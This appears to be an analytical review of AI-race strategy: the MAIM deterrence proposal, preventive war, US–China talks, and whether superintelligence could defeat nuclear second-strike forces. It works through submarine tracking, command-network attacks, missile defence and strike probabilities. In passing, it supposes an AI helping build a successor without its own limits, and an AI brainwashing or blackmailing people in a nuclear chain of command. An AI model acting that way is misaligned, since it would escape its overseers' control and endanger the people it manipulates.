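Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the vulnerability of rival states' data centres could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, under which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that no state would expect such a bid to succeed, because an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.

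MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened, and both sides know roughly what would trigger it. Under MAIM, a state has to act on its own judgement that a rival's research has gone too far. If it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial project, and if it waits too long, it may be unable to stop the rival.

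In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal soon after it appeared. Rendall and colleagues cite both papers for contrasting views on whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival. If they would not, carrying out the threat would mean bombing a nuclear power. A later essay in a RAND newsletter, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes the proposal as relying on "threats of preventive war" and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

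Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. This policy of resilience conflicts with MAIM, because a state can't deter its rival by threatening data centres it can no longer disable. Resilience looks like the safer policy while AI progress is gradual. But if a single project could disarm everyone else, hardening its data centres would protect the project its rivals feared.

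### Could the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could solve the commitment problem directly, by convincing its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. A government can normally show good faith by making a sacrifice that an insincere government would refuse to make. Such signals work badly here because an aggressive state on its way to dominance gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war. It would make the same sacrifice, wait, and then exploit its advantage.

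Public promises have a similar weakness. Breaking a promise usually damages a state's reputation, but a state that dominated the world would need its reputation less. Its intentions could also change. Voters might elect a more aggressive government, or the same leaders might want more once they could get it.

A stronger measure would be for the United States to put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. In the worked example, the rising state gains 0.4 a period after the shift by pushing its rival from 0.6 down to 0.2. That comes to 1.6 over four periods, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 1.6. It would also have to be held where a dominant state could not seize it.

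The United States could also try to build AI that refuses to help subjugate other countries. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check that the model had not changed and that no secret model existed. An AI that refused reliably might still invent technologies that people could use for conquest, or help build a successor without the same limits.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about partial reassurance. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. American promises then need only reduce the rival's fear enough to make waiting better than war. In the example where war does the rival little harm, the promises would have to bring *s* down from, say, 0.35 to below 0.25. Several weak measures together might do that, even if none of them would convince a rival that was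 certain of the threat.

### War games and policy

War games give some idea of how people might react under pressure. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Katzke and Futerman cite the same game as evidence that runners-up regularly fight. However, the players know from the rules what the technology can do, and their own cities are not at risk.

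RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), looked at an earlier stage of a race. In six runs, participants advised an American president. They first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to reach it recommended a more aggressive response, while those more worried about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about the technology matter a great deal, but six discussions can't show how often a real government would attack.

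Policy researchers now discuss strikes openly. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in August 2026, Jacob Stokes considers what the United States should do if a surprise breakthrough put China on course to reach AGI first. He writes that the government should consider extreme actions, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China has AGI. According to an AI-generated notice on an OECD incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), critics widely called the idea reckless. The notice's headline goes further than Stokes, who raises strikes as an option in one scenario. Such strikes would still be an attack on a nuclear power's territory to prevent a monopoly, the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash consider less likely.

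The two governments also held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Donald Trump uses that term for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about AI far more capable than people. An incident channel could help one side explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. It does much less about the commitment problem, because promises made in talks don't bind either side, though Patell and Guest think that regular talks could help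 governments negotiate more binding commitments.

### Judging how close a rival is

A government would lack some of the numbers it needed to use the worked example. Suppose again that nuclear war causes a loss of 0.9 a period and that the state keeps 0.6 a period if the shift never comes. If the shift does come, the rival's advantage is so complete that the state can no longer fight back. The table shows how likely the shift must be before the state attacks.

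| Value of being dominated, per period | The state attacks if the probability of the shift is above |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100% (it never attacks) |
| −1 | 69% |
| −2 | 42% |
| −5 | 20% |

Two advisers could accept the same model and the same intelligence reports and still disagree about war, because one thinks domination would mean humiliation and the other thinks it would mean destruction. They can use the model to work out which changes make an attack more tempting, but not how likely an attack is.

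Estimating the probability of the shift is also harder than it was with the atomic bomb. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive debris within days, and the US government knew its monopoly was over. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what the AI inside can do. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Even participants in the Two Moonshots exercise had to judge whether an American company's claim to have reached AGI was true.

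*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that American projects probably can't keep their technical progress secret from Chinese spies. But it notes that doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Chinese leaders could therefore have accurate information about an American project and still not see it as a threat.

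Whether this uncertainty makes an attack more or less likely is unclear. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, suggests that uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure. Secrecy also makes Fearon's other explanation for war relevant, since each side may overestimate its own strength. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already hacked its systems.

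Experts have few precedents. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The best reason to doubt that a rival would attack China or the United States is that both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon, in an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that nuclear arsenals would survive even superintelligence. If governments believed that, they would have much less reason to attack, because a rival with superintelligence still could not disarm them.

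## Technical assessments: could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

When Russell and others urged the West to confront the Soviet Union before 1949, the Soviets had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States, Russia and China now have nuclear arsenals built to survive an attack. A country with superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over them only through a disarming first strike, or a defence that stopped almost everything fired in return.

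In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the 2025 RAND collection, Fearon argues that greater wealth or a better army would not be enough to dominate a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population, and before nuclear weapons a determined great power could have overrun such a country. Now it is fairly safe from invasion, because it could destroy some of the invader's cities without first defeating the invader's army. Fearon compares conventional wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. If he is right, even the explosive industrial growth that Shulman describes would give a country little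 power over a nuclear-armed rival unless it could also neutralise the rival's weapons.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt it. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, they discussed three ways to try: destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and shooting down the missiles.

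### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos stay in one place, so the difficult targets are submarines and the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Winter-Levy says they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could detect faint traces of a submarine by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean". Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large constellation of satellites could find submarines and missile-carrying trucks, and that underwater drones could then follow the submarines. The trucks may be easier to find, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts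 can examine.

A surprise attack in peacetime would also face fewer hidden targets. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that most nuclear powers have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea.

During some periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States could not have carried out a disarming strike.

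Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A government can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States in Lake Superior, where enemy navies could not reach them. Random choices also help. Even a superintelligence could not predict the result of a commander's private coin toss, because it would lack the necessary physical information.

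The defender can also use AI to deceive the attacker. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature, and AI that inserts fake images into an enemy's satellite feed. Edward Geist of RAND expects AI to improve deception so much that it could preserve deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes AI in this role as a "fog of war machine".

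According to Fearon's summary, Geist also makes a more ambitious argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. To find every weapon, an attacker has to combine readings from many sensors and work out which readings come from the same object. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the detections, and a third sensor that also detects ten raises the number of possible matchings to about 13 trillion. Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science show that no computer could solve the full problem in a usable amount of time.

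Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist, with good reason. Proofs of intractability usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and computers often find good approximate answers to such problems. But an attacker that has to find every submarine can't settle for an approximation, and the defender will try to make the problem as hard as possible. Geist's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt a perfect strike than one that merely destroys more weapons than before.

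### Disabling command and control

An attacker could instead try to block the launch order. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably could not take over a rival's early-warning system outright, but could confuse it or slow it down. Winter-Levy thinks even a short delay might help, because it would give the attacker more time to find and destroy the rival's weapons.

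Fearon replies that nuclear powers already isolate much of their command equipment from outside networks and could do so more thoroughly. They could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The effects of a cyberattack would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

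Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to set off retaliation if an attack killed its leadership, and Russia reportedly still has it. An attack that killed Russia's leaders might therefore trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

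The cyber route is the hardest to assess because command networks are among a state's most secret systems. Fearon says he would be surprised if engineers could not make the radio links impenetrable, but this is an informed guess. He also has no countermeasure to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail people in the chain of command, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that case.

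### Shooting down the missiles

A missile from Russia or China would take less than 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each missile, it could engage 11 missiles, and each would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting through, assuming the misses were independent. This might stop a small North Korean attack, but not an attack by Russia, which has hundreds of missiles.

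The main obstacle to missile defence is cost. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender can't afford to match new missiles with interceptors. If AI did most of the design and engineering, an interceptor might cost only $100,000, and building more would become worthwhile. He thinks a superpower could then afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

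Pimpale's evidence for such a large saving is incomplete. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, he finds that research accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration for 21 to 22 per cent, and production for the rest. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. To cut them to a tenth, AI would also have to reduce production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper too, since a $100,000 star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But that is only one example. His claim that the cost advantage would reverse also assumes that the other side's costs stay the same, although a rival only slightly behind in AI would be cutting its own.

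Fearon expects a nuclear power to get around better missile defences. It could use more decoys, or hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also deliver warheads without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that carries a nuclear warhead, partly because it is concerned about American missile defence. A government could also smuggle weapons into the attacker's country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. An AI that could catch every smuggler might prevent this, but Fearon does not see how anyone could be confident that it would.

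### How good would an attack have to be?

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
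| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all of about 100 targets, an attacker needs about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one. Submarines make the task harder, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

If the attacker could fire at each launcher three times, with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying it each time, it would have almost a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100. But the attempts are independent only if the misses are random. If the attacker has mistaken a decoy for a launcher, firing at the decoy two more times will not destroy the launcher.

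Failures with a common cause can help or hurt the attacker. At one extreme, the whole attack depends on a single piece of software that has a 95 per cent chance of working. On average, five launchers still survive, but the chance of destroying all 100 is 95 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if failures were independent. The other 5 per cent of the time, all 100 survive and the attacker suffers full retaliation. A shared flaw can also make a plan that looks almost perfect less likely to succeed. If each launcher has a 99.95 per cent chance of destruction when the plan works, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has fooled the whole system, the chance of complete success falls from 95 to about 86 per cent.

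Missile defence would make an imperfect strike more useful. Suppose the strike destroys 95 per cent of the launchers on average, each surviving launcher fires one missile, and the defence stops 90 per cent of those missiles. The chance that none gets through is then about 61 per cent, again assuming independence. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the defence would have to stop about 99 per cent of the missiles fired.

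An attacker could not confirm such figures in advance. To be 95 per cent confident that an attack would fail against fewer than one launcher in 2,000, it would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a failure. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that it could not run even one full rehearsal against the real targets. A practice cyberattack on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that reported the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty, and would risk the country on that report.

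However, the attacker might accept some surviving launchers. If it accepted up to five, the 95 per cent attack would succeed about 62 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy says many academics think such a success would be meaningless, because even a tenth of the Russian arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long been based on the view that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. How many surviving launchers a government would accept is a political question, and the answer affects the odds of success far more than small improvements in the technology.

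Patell and Guest cite another assessment, by Coates, as a forthcoming manuscript. They report that Coates concludes a state with sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, because the technical conditions are so demanding. Coates defines the advantage strictly, as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest give little of Coates's reasoning, so the assessment adds less to the debate than Fearon's detailed argument.

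### Would there be time for countermeasures?

Countermeasures work only if the defender adopts them in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons offer only temporary protection, and that a country without comparable AI could not improve its forces quickly enough. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could develop a working first-strike capability in two to five years. He expects the attacker to respond to each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next.

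Winter-Levy agrees that there could be dangerous periods if AI progress produced military advantages faster than rivals adapted. The danger would depend heavily on how visible the advantage was. Other countries would notice a vast network of ocean sensors or a shield of orbiting interceptors long before it was complete, but they might not notice if a rival's AI suddenly became much better at reading satellite images the rival already had.

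A defender could build decoys and cover roads in two to five years without advanced AI, but a new class of submarine could take longer. The attacker would also need time to test and build its new weapons, so a very fast takeoff is most dangerous where better software alone is enough, as in analysing intelligence or attacking computer networks.

A more basic reply to the sceptics is that nobody can use today's knowledge to set limits on what a mind far better than ours could do. A physicist in 1900 who listed every way to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb. Fearon calls this argument "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that the laws of physics allow, he says, the possible threats are endless and there is no way to protect against them. The only rational policy would then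 be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

Fearon's answer counts against anyone who uses an unspecified capability to justify a race, because they have to explain why the AI could defeat every countermeasure and still obey its owner. It does not show that arsenals would survive, since an unforeseen method might exist whether or not it is useful to plan for one. But some of the limits Fearon relies on would hold for any AI, however intelligent. For example, it could not know the result of a coin toss before it happened, or read a code that existed only on paper in a locked room it could not observe.

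### Partial success and the danger in a crisis

An AI that could not disarm a nuclear power might still reduce the damage from retaliation. Fearon thinks a government would still be unlikely to plan an attack, because it would be complicated and impossible to test, and few political goals would be worth the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

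Suppose a country would suffer harm of 100 if its rival struck first, 90 if it struck first itself, and none if neither attacked. If it thinks the chance of a rival attack is *q*, waiting has an expected harm of 100*q*, so it should strike only if *q* is above 90 per cent. Now suppose AI reduces the harm from striking first to 40. In normal times, when *q* might be 1 per cent, attacking would still be far worse than waiting. But in a crisis the country would have reason to strike once *q* passed 40 per cent. Its rival could work this out too, and would become more afraid of an attack and more inclined to strike first.

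Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch their own weapons. The Modern War Institute finds that a government that doubts its information about the nuclear balance may build more weapons, but may also be less confident that an attack would succeed.

Some measures that protect an arsenal would increase the risk of nuclear war. A government that fears losing its communications may let lower-ranking officers launch without orders from the top. This makes retaliation more certain if the capital is destroyed, but one of those officers could also start a nuclear war by mistake.
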